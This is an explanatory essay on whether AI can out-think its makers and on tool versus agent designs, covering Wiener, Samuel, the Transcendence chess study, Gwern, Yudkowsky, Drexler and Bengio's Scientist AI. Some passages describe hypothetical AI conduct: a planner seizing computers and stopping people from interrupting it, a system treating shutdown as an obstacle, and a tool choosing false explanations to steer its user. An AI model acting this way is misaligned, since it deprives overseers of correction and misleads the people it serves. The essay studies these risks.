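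Wiener also described the programs' weaknesses. They considered a fixed list of factors, and they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. This was because they used the same strategy throughout the game, although position matters more than direct attack once few pieces are left. He suggested having the program search separately for a policy suited to a nearly empty board. So the program surpassed its programmer in the part of the game that its learning method covered, but stayed weak where no one had yet thought to give it something to learn.

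Arthur Samuel of IBM disagreed with Wiener, although he had more reason than most people to be impressed by such programs. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a *Fortune* article, includes a photograph of him at an IBM computer in 1959, playing against the checkers program that bears his name. His reply appeared in *Science* in September 1960 and is excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put in comes out. The version in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which shows that he was answering Wiener. According to Samuel, any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.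 He said that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Part of this disagreement is about what "put in" means. Samuel could accept that a checkers program beats its programmer and still say that nothing new had come out, if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the recorded games, including a brilliant move that nobody foresaw. Wiener used the phrase for what designers understand and can control. In Samuel's sense, it is nearly always true that a program returns only what was put in, but this doesn't tell us whether the program can outplay the programmer. An essay in Creative Computing (1977) made the same point. It accepted that a computer owes whatever it does to a program, but said it was wrong to conclude that the computer can be no more intelligent than the programmer.

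The two men did disagree about control. Samuel saw no reason to worry about a machine without a will, since a machine that wants nothing will not rebel. But most of Wiener's examples do not involve rebellion. He imagined a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and bankrupts the owner by making an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In both cases the trouble comes from getting exactly what someone asked for. Samuel's claim that a machine only follows instructions does not answer Wiener's worry, which assumes that the machine follows them.

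Wiener also worried about speed. He allowed that people might in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but he thought they could come to understand it long after the machine had finished, too late for it to be of use. Samuel's point about the will does not address this either.

Samuel's objection has more force against Wiener's remark about slavery. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also to obey, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought many clever Greek philosophers must have ended up directing the less intelligent Romans who owned them. The Greeks in this example had wishes of their own, which Samuel denied that machines have. Armstrong's worry about plans that users cannot judge applies even to a tool without wishes, but Wiener did not make that argument here. His remark also does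 not show that partial obedience is incompatible with great skill. A checkers program that beats its owner and stops when he switches it off has both. Dennett's "mindless slave" gets its power from having no mind to distract it, which is close to the opposite of Wiener's view.

People have nevertheless continued to quote the remark. Gwern Branwen used it as an epigraph in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay arguing that people will prefer agents to tools.

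Two decades later, Samuel (1981) returned to Wiener in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer about computers. This was partly because Wiener believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. Samuel said that Wiener was wrong about this and had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones, but he still thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified. He thought machines could do far more than Wiener had once supposed and still have no purposes of their own, which is very nearly the idea of a tool AI.

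### Answers that nobody has yet

Turing's paper illustrates his point about consequences with a puzzle, which is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who understands the question has all the information needed to answer it, but few people see the answer at once. A program can test each number from 51 up until it reaches 81, where 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The person asking learns something from the program, even though the question already determined the answer.

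The Rubik's Cube shows how hard it can be to work out what simple rules imply. The cube has six faces, and a player can turn any of them a quarter-turn either way or a half-turn, which gives 18 possible moves. The rules take a minute to explain, and they determine how many moves are enough to solve the cube from the worst possible starting position, but that number is much harder to work out.

Arithmetic alone shows that most positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 17 moves to solve. The corner and edge pieces can form about 43 quintillion arrangements (a quintillion is a 1 followed by 18 zeros). There are 18 choices for the first move and at most 15 useful ones for each move after that, since turning the same face twice in a row is a waste. That makes about 8.4 quintillion sequences of 16 moves or fewer, which can reach at most about a fifth of the arrangements. But this kind of counting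 cannot show whether the worst position needs 17, 20 or 25 moves.

Yudkowsky (2012) wrote in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that it took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a computer algorithm that could solve any position in at most 20. During those three decades, people knew the cube's rules perfectly but did not know that 20 was the most moves any position needed.

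A computer that processed a billion positions a second would need nearly 1,400 years to go through them one at a time, so mathematicians had to find ways to handle many positions together. For example, a position and its mirror image need the same number of moves, so solving one settles both. They also needed only to show that each position had some solution of 20 moves or fewer, rather than find the shortest one.

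Yudkowsky argued that nobody can find 20-move solutions to the cube with the ordinary planning ability of a human brain. People managed it by understanding the structure of the problem and writing programs that search in a quite different way. He concluded that to beat humanity at such problems, a tool must be able to do original research in computer science and write its own code. The cube supports Turing's point about the value of working out consequences, but it also partly supports Lovelace, because people supplied the ideas that made the search possible. Recent mathematical discoveries are better evidence on whether a system can supply such ideas itself.

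Yudkowsky also discussed more ordinary software, such as route planners. A route planner usually can't examine every route in the time available, so it uses approximate search methods. One common method guarantees only that its route will be within a known factor of the best. Several routes may meet that standard, and the one it returns depends on how the search works as well as on what the user asked for.

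### Why copying many people can beat each of them

The cube program worked from rules that people understood completely, but the makers of a system trained on human examples also put in a mass of material that they have not read. Whether such a system can be better than the people it learns from depends on how those people's mistakes are related.

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, even though each judge is still right only 70% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%.

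If the judges all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the group is right 70% of the time however many people join it. Real judges usually share some of their mistakes but not all. Suppose every judge gets the same one question in five wrong, and on the others each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each judge is still right on 70% of questions overall, but the majority can never do better than 80%.

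| Number of judges | Independent errors | One question in five fools everyone | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% | 70% |

Voting makes judges who are usually wrong even less accurate. If three judges are each right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right only about 35% of the time. When there are many possible answers, though, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of people choose it and the other 70% scatter over a dozen wrong answers, it can easily be the most popular.

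A system that imitates many people can take a vote of this kind without anyone organising it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens and tested it on chess. They call it "transcendence" when a model outscores every expert who produced its training data.

They first proved that plain imitation is not enough. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data, and a model learns to copy them perfectly. In any position, it plays each move as often as the players do on average. If R₁ is the average score that the first player's moves earn, R₂ the second's, and so on, then the model's average score is

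(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average cannot be higher than the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best player, even with unlimited data. Dennett's claim that a system cannot transcend its database is correct for a model that copies its sources in this way.

The result changes when the model stops copying how often people play each move. A language model produces a probability for each possible next step, and a setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how the program chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it uses the probabilities as they are. To lower the temperature, the program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, then at τ = 0.1 the program plays the first about 90% of the time. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

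The model's probabilities are an average over the players, so its most likely move is the one they favour most as a group, and choosing it amounts to taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat its best source at low temperature exactly when always choosing the most likely move would beat that source.

A program can outperform its source even if it learns from only one person. If a player finds the best move 90% of the time and otherwise moves at random, a perfect copy of her makes just as many random moves. Running the copy at low temperature, which favors its most likely moves, removes these blunders because each one is much rarer than the best move. The copy then plays better than she does.

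Low-temperature copying also works when people are good at different things. Suppose one player always finds the best opening move but plays endgames at random, and another does the reverse. In an opening position with 20 legal moves, the first player always chooses the best one and the second chooses it one time in twenty. Averaged over the two players, the best move has a probability of 52.5% and each of the others 2.5%. The same happens in endgames. A low-temperature copy therefore plays both parts of the game well, which neither player does, without being told which player is better at which part.

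The proofs assume that every player contributes equally in every kind of position. Zhang and colleagues noted that plain imitation might be enough without this assumption. For example, if the opening specialist had recorded only openings and the other player only endgames, copying them exactly would produce a good all-round player at any temperature. Human writing is often divided this way, with plumbers writing about pipes and cardiologists about hearts. This probably explains much of why a language model can answer a wider range of questions than any one of the people whose text it learned from.

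### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess website. The full collection for January to October 2023 has about a billion games. They trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. A chess rating estimates a player's strength from results. By the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points.

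Each model had 50 million adjustable numbers, which was small for a language model even in 2024. It learned to predict the next character in a written record of the game. It received no rules, no view of the board and no information about how strong the players were. It could produce illegal moves, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

The team then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced difficulty levels. To rate those levels on the Lichess scale, they had Stockfish play several hundred games against programs that imitate human players of known strength. The weakest level was rated about 1550 and the strongest about 2140.

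At a temperature of 0.001, where the model nearly always plays its most likely move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the best players it was trained on, and by the same formula a player with that lead should score about 95%. At higher temperatures the models did not surpass the players they were trained on, as the team had expected from the proof.

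The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions where lowering the temperature helped a great deal. This fits the idea of a vote. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make a serious mistake at a critical moment. If different players make different mistakes, the most popular move in such a position will often be sound.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity in its training data. Better players may make fewer mistakes that cancel out, leaving fewer for a vote to remove. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, so another possible explanation is that this is roughly as well as a model of this size can play without seeing the board, whoever it learns from. Training larger models on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

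The ratings also have a margin of error, since the models played a computer program rather than the people whose games they had learned from. This matters little for the model with the limit of 1000, because its gap is so large, but the gap for the model with the limit of 1300 is less secure. The experiment shows that a system trained only by imitation can be clearly better than everyone it imitates, but since 1500 is an ordinary amateur's rating, it does not show that imitating amateurs can produce a grandmaster.

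### Combining what different people know

An imitator can outperform its sources in ways other than removing their errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising removes errors, as with the player who sometimes moves at random. In selection, the model learns to rely on whichever source is good at the kind of problem it faces, as with the opening and endgame specialists. In generalization, the model uses what the sources know to do something that none of them could do.

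Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world of facts as a knowledge graph, which is a network of things and the relations between them. They had simulated experts, each with a different area of expertise, write the training data. Unlike with human text, the researchers decide what every expert knows, so they can check whether an answer was available to any of them. They found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model go beyond its sources.

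A simple case shows why generalization matters most for the question of new thought. Suppose one person knows that a composer was born in a certain village, and another knows which river runs through the village but has never heard of the composer. Neither can name the river that runs through the composer's birthplace, but a system that has learned from both may be able to. The answer follows from what the two people knew, just as 81 follows from Turing's puzzle, but a vote could not have produced it because neither person would have chosen it.

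This is still a long way from a scientific discovery. Identifying the composer's river takes only two facts, and someone has already asked the question that connects them. Experiments with simulated experts make it easy to see what a model has combined, but they don't measure how often this happens with real text, which mixes knowledge, repetition and error.

### Shared errors and missing skills

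Lowering the temperature can make a system worse, because it removes rare mistakes but makes common ones more frequent. If 60% of players fall for a trap, a plain imitator falls for it 60% of the time, while a low-temperature imitator falls for it nearly always. People who learned from the same textbook or believe the same rumour will often be wrong in the same way, and adding more of them to the data does not help, as the middle column of the table shows. The system may also become more consistent as it becomes more wrong, so users cannot treat consistency as a sign that an answer is right.

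A vote also cannot choose an answer that nobody gives. If no player in the data would ever play a certain move in a certain position, a perfect imitator gives it a probability of zero, and zero raised to any power is still zero. In practice the limit is less strict. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every chess game reaches a position that no one has played before, so the Lichess models could not look up what people had done and had to extend patterns from similar positions. When Zhang and colleagues examined one model's internal representations, they found that it had grouped positions partly by which side was winning, although nobody had labelled them that way. A system that extends patterns may produce a move that none of its sources would have found, but it may equally extend them wrongly, and imitation alone gives it no way to tell which it has done.

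To correct a mistake that everyone makes, a system needs information from outside the examples, such as the result of a game or the output of a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. The checkers program that Wiener described already used game results in 1960. Because it adjusted its weights to fit the games that ended in wins, it could learn that a popular way of playing loses. Modern reinforcement learning uses the same idea on a far larger scale.

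Learning from results has its own limits. Turing noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows. A win or loss likewise gives a program little information about the dozens of moves that led to it, which is why such programs need so many games. A checkers program can easily play that many, and the rules decide who has won. Wiener pointed out that a machine learning to fight a war would have to practise on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, he wrote, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

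## Whether agents must be more capable than tools

An agent can make its own attempts and learn from the results, while a tool depends on someone else to make them. Gwern Branwen argued that this will make agents better thinkers as well as faster workers. Even if he is right, a tool can out-think its user, because it may be less capable than the best agent but far more capable than any person. But the larger the gap between agents and tools, the more capability people give up by keeping a system as a tool.

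### What a planner needs inside

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2012 answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, that a version of Google Maps for every kind of problem would need most of the machinery of an agent. "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides," he wrote. He did not claim there that agents are more capable.

He listed four components that Karnofsky took for granted in his sketch. Suppose a health official asks for a plan to reduce malaria in her district. The program has to work out what she would count as success, since moving everyone out of the district would also reduce malaria there. It needs a model of the world to predict what bed nets or a new drug would do. It needs a way to find good plans without examining every possible one. And it has to explain its plan so that she can judge it. An agent with the same assignment could skip the explanation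 but would need the other three.

Yudkowsky thought explaining a recommendation was harder than it sounds. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could insist on plans that people understand, but then the program needs a standard for choosing among explanations. If the standard is the user's happiness, the program may steer her towards drugs. If the standard is good outcomes, the best explanation may be a false one that leads her to do the right thing. Either standard rewards the program for choosing words by their effect on the user, which Karnofsky had said a tool had no reason to do.

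Karnofsky's tool avoids this because it scores only plans and displays the highest-scoring one by a fixed routine. But a very long plan displayed that way would be unreadable, and letting the program summarise it brings back Armstrong's worry about who really decides.

The search may also cause trouble. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* that a sophisticated program may start by planning its search, including what data to gather and which computers to use. The plan could begin with getting more computers and stopping people from interrupting it. Given this risk, Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see what determined its output.

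These objections concern the safety of tools. On capability, however, Yudkowsky's argument supports the view that tools can match agents. If a tool and an agent have the same model of the world and the same search, they will find the same plan, and displaying a plan doesn't make it worse. An agent can therefore be more capable only if it acts sooner on what it finds or has learned more beforehand. Gwern argued that agents have both advantages.

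### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the machine's analysis and five for a person to read it and approve.

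| Machine's part | Total time | Speed-up | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 minutes | 1 | 50% |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 minutes | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 minutes | 1.98 | 99% |
| Instant | 5 minutes | 2 | 100% |

If a machine and a person each spend five minutes on a task, even a perfect tool can only double the speed, because the person still takes five minutes. The temptation to remove her also grows as the machine improves. At the start, removing her would make the process twice as fast. Once the machine's part is ten times faster, removing her cuts the total time from 5.5 minutes to 30 seconds, which is 11 times faster.

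Gwern's example was high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky had pointed out that most software already works without approval, such as when a computer moves data around in memory or a car changes its fuel mix. In his view, people notice the programs that require their approval and forget the rest.

The delay matters much less in slow work. If a drug trial takes two years and a committee needs a week to approve it, removing the committee saves less than 1% of the time. People can also approve many small decisions at once, for example by setting a spending limit, but a system that acts freely within a limit is already partly an agent.

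None of this shows that the agent reasons better. Gwern's evidence about quality comes from "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. If so, the person made the team worse because the tool had become the better player. This is a reason to prefer an agent, but also an example of a tool out-thinking its user.

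### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's more interesting argument is that agents will be better than tools at pure inference because they can choose their data. He draws on active learning, in which a system decides which data to obtain next.

Suppose an engineer knows that a type of bracket breaks at some load between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and she wants to find that load to within one kilogram. Each test uses a new bracket and shows only whether it holds at one chosen load. If she fixes all the loads in advance and spaces them evenly, she needs about 1,000 tests. She could instead choose each load after seeing the last result, starting at 500 kilograms. If that bracket holds, she tries 750, and if the next one breaks, she tries 625. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests narrow it to less than one kilogram, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

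Finding a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε evenly spaced tests, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the result of each test determines the next. For one part in a million, that is a million tests compared with 20. Gwern took the general result from Settles's survey of active learning, which gives it for a simple problem of this kind.

The saving is smaller if, for example, the brackets vary and the engineer has to repeat tests near the breaking point. Choosing one test at a time can also be slow. If every test takes a week and she has room for all the brackets at once, the 1,000 fixed tests take one week, while the ten chosen one at a time take ten weeks. As a compromise, she could test 31 loads at once, which divides the range into 32 parts, and then test 31 more within the part where the bracket breaks. That takes 62 tests and two weeks.

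The calculation doesn't require the system that chooses the tests to run them too. A tool could display "try 625 kilograms next", and the engineer could load the bracket and type in the result. She would still need only ten tests. Karnofsky meant his tool to do this, since it could recommend collecting more data. The drop from 1,000 tests to ten therefore comes from how the tests are chosen, and autonomy saves only the time the engineer spends reading ten recommendations.

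If a system makes enough choices, though, the time people take to approve them becomes decisive. A Go program that improves by playing against itself makes far too many moves for anyone to approve. Gwern cited AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then improved greatly through self-play. But those games took place on a simulated board, and someone who asks the finished program for advice is using it as a tool. The example shows that acting can be valuable in training, but not that a system must keep acting in the world once people use it.

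Many of Gwern's other examples involve even less contact with the world. He counted a neural network as showing a kind of agency when it chooses which parts of an input to concentrate on or how long to work on a hard question, and a program when it chooses the settings for training another program. These choices can improve answers or reduce the computation needed to produce them. But a system that makes these choices and then displays its answer still fits the definition of a tool as a system that reports to a person. Much of the essay therefore explains how to build better tools.

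Exploration is a harder case for tools. Gwern asked how a system could learn to pick things up from recordings of a robot arm moving at random. If a grip takes ten correct movements in a row, and each random movement has a one in ten chance of being right, only about one recording in ten billion will show a success. An agent that can try things and build on what nearly works should learn sooner, though agents also struggle when success is this rare.

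Recordings need not be random. People can film themselves picking up cups, and a system that learns from the film benefits from the exploring they have already done. But the film leaves out whatever people avoid. In Go, for example, a player can copy each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Gwern wrote that this strategy is so bad that it doesn't appear in records of human games, and that programs trained only on those records may respond to it poorly. More records of such games would not help. Someone has to produce the missing examples, and a tool can request them only if it can identify the gaps in what it has learned.

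### An agent can always decline to act

Gwern also offered what he called a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, and it can also act. It can therefore just give answers when acting is useless, and do better than a tool when acting helps. More generally, adding options to a set never makes the best available option worse.

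Suppose one medical system reads charts and gets 80% of diagnoses right, and a second has the same abilities but can also order blood tests. The second may reach 90% if the tests are useful, and it can skip them and stay at 80% if they aren't.

The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible systems, not the ones people build. A system that has not yet learned which tests are useless will order some of them. Gwern himself wrote that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from its experiments. He also admitted that agents can be harder to build, need more computing power and use up data learning to use their extra freedom. An agent may therefore be worse than a tool built on the same budget. The proof also does not give the size of the agent's advantage, which could be zero. Gwern acknowledged that a reader might accept the proof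 and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

More importantly for the tool's user, the proof compares agents only with tools, not with people. If the doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right, the tool 80% and the agent 90%, the proof holds and the tool still out-thinks the doctor. The doctor can also order blood tests when the tool recommends them. A competent user working with a tool can take most of the actions an agent can, but more slowly. Experiments are needed to measure how much an agent's freedom adds in practice.

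### Long tasks and wanting

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) makes a different argument, that a system's success at tasks that take months and keep going wrong is more or less the same fact as its having wants. So8res is the online name of Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

He used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which concerns what a system does and not what it feels. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Building a new kind of aircraft involves one unexpected obstacle after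 another, so anything that reliably finishes the job must keep working towards the same goal after each setback.

Soares added, with less argument, that the target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people came to want things such as good food and company, and later invented birth control. If an AI system acquired its goals in a similar way, it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

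The argument is convincing for whatever completes the project, but a tool need not do that alone. An engineer could tell a tool every morning what went wrong the day before and ask what to do next. Its plans might be better than any she could make, and the project might survive many setbacks. She and the tool would jointly keep returning to the target, so as a pair they would want the aircraft in Soares's sense. But only she would keep the target from one day to the next, and the tool would stop planning if she stopped asking.

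Soares's point still applies while a system works on a single answer. A system that works for hours on a proof will run into dead ends, and it has to keep looking after each one. Soares said that a chess program shows this sort of wanting, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But a chess program can also display its moves for a person to play. So a system can want things in his sense and still be a tool, as long as the wanting ends with the task. Whether it does depends on how developers train the system. Soares's analogy with evolution is a reason to doubt that it will, though it is not evidence about any particular system.

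A review posted beneath *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* called its main point correct but obvious. The reviewer listed several ways to avoid the danger. One was to use oracles with people in the loop instead of building systems that complete long tasks alone. This option sidesteps the argument without refuting it, and it means accepting the delays that Amdahl's law describes.

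### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed getting general ability from many systems instead of one. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", in which each system performs a limited task and together they can do nearly anything. To develop a drug, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third design a trial. Each could outperform any human specialist at its task without pursuing the goal of selling a drug. In Gwern's summary, Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

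Bostrom had already objected to a similar idea, arguing that a modern economy contains an enormous range of tasks and that many would change before programmers finished writing software for each. Software that can learn new tasks itself would be much more useful. Language models support his point, since the same model can translate a letter and debug a program. But a general model can still work as a service. A company can give it one limited job at a time and discard its working memory afterwards, so that it has broad abilities but no continuing project.

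Drexler expected that dangerous agents could still emerge fairly easily, and he wanted people to have powerful, manageable systems available when that happened. His disagreement with Gwern is therefore mostly about which kind of system people will choose, and only partly about what a tool can do.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a highly capable system without goals is the "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They described agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. For example, a person who is fully conscious but completely paralysed may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. The Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence, very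 little goal-directedness and very few affordances.

Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, gives an example in which the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. An ordinary language model instead computes how likely each word is to come next. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained this way would become more likely to repeat them.

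The designers want to prevent this by rewriting the training data, a step they call contextualization. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs go in as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source made a claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give an example in *The Scientist AI*: the statement that the Sun revolves around the Earth is false, but the statement that Ptolemy wrote this is true. The system has to infer whether a claim is true from how well it explains the rest of the evidence. If a thousand more people said that the Earth is flat, the system would learn about those people but little about the Earth. This might correct the shared human errors that defeat ordinary imitation, provided the data contain enough measurements to expose them.

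The designers also restrict training with a rule they call consequence invariance. Training may reward the Predictor for fitting a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone reads its predictions. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to be right. Developers could break the rule unintentionally, for instance by releasing several versions of a program and keeping the one users respond to best. Gwern suspected that Google Maps is developed this way and suggested that it might therefore be a disguised agent whose reward is website traffic.

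A Predictor that only scores statements would produce few new ideas, so the design adds a second component that proposes hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues say it is acceptable for this generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral Predictor determines how much weight they get. A mathematician can likewise accept a suggestion from someone she distrusts if she can check the proof. If this works, the system could offer explanations that its users had not thought of, even though it has no goal.

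The system also uses the Predictor to screen the Predictor's own answers. Ordinary code queries it for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm from 1 to 99 to 3 to 7, a factor of about 42.

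This protection fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore tried to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They proved that, under their assumptions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they imagine all the Predictors that random starting values could produce and group them by how well they fit the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

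The inequality is easy to establish, but the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious plot would require many wrong safety estimates that all fit together. If a plot took 20 independent mistakes, each with a chance of one in ten, its probability would be one in 10²⁰. But mistakes often have a common cause, as when judges all get the same question wrong. If one false belief produced all 20, the probability would be one in ten. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by counting only independent mistakes, and they concede that the argument can fail if training barely penalises the harmful errors. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They suggest an experiment to check this but report no measured value for R or C.

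The theorem also leaves out misuse by people and harm from honest mistakes. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished procedure. It argues that the Predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computation, but this does not show that an affordable version would match an ordinary language model. The experimental work on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models detect disturbances to their internal activity, and does not involve a trained Scientist AI. As of mid-2026, the proposal has a safety argument but no published performance results to compare with an agent's.

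The Scientist AI's designers have an answer to Gwern. Fornasiere and colleagues say that it performs no experiments itself and does not desire knowledge beyond what it can deduce from past data. Bengio and colleagues add that people, or code that anyone can inspect, may gather data for it. In the bracket example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that a bracket holds at each load, and a few lines of code would pick the load where that chance is closest to 50%. The engineer would run the test and add the result to the next question. This reproduces the ten-test search without training the Predictor on the consequences of its answers. The system would still lack whatever it might learn from millions of its own attempts in the world, and the paper does not estimate how much that is worth.

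*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that people could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent with the kind of loop that Tallinn described in 2011. Bengio has since come to see this partly as an opportunity. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said that the honest predictor could become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio is the leading advocate of a non-agentic system, and his wish to build agents on top of it suggests that Gwern was right about the demand for them.

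### How the 2012 predictions turned out

Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of how general AI would work. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Ben_West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how this prediction and the replies to it had held up. ChatGPT, which had appeared a few months earlier, could discuss almost any subject but did nothing until someone typed a message.

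One reply to the post credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. That has become clearer since 2023, as companies have put models into harnesses and sold the results as agents. Karnofsky was right that a system that only answers questions could have very general ability, but wrong if he expected people to be content with such a system.

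Gwern's record is also mixed. His economic prediction has held up well, since developers prefer agents for many jobs. His claim that agents would be more intelligent is harder to judge, because the same model usually serves as both chatbot and agent. Its reinforcement learning supports his view that acting improves inference, but chatbot users benefit too from what the model learned by acting.

Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could easily specify what a user wants. Other replies to West's post noted that ChatGPT usually understood requests without taking them absurdly literally. One of them attributed this to imitation learning, which gives a model a good grasp of what people mean. Nobody had to write down a formula for the user's wishes, which Karnofsky's sketch had seemed to require. Yudkowsky's worry about explanations has held up better, because a model that learns from people's approval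 partly learns which words have the desired effect on them.

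## Blind tests of systems against experts

A blind test is the most direct way to find out whether a system gives better answers than experts. In such a test, either nobody taking part knows the right answers yet or the judges don't know who wrote which answer. Systems have matched or beaten experts in several fields, but some of those experts were much stronger than others, and some tests cover only a small part of what the experts do.

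### Chess, Go and proteins

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played six games against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. It won two, lost one and drew three. It examined around 200 million positions a second and had a library of openings that grandmasters had helped prepare. An IBM employee sat at the board and made the moves Deep Blue displayed.

Six games are weak evidence about who is better. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points under the usual formula, and Kasparov would have won the match if he had won the last game. Later programs settled the question, as the best ones run on ordinary computers and have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest any person has reached. People and programs have separate rating lists, so the gap is approximate, but a player who really was 700 points behind would expect to score less than 2%.

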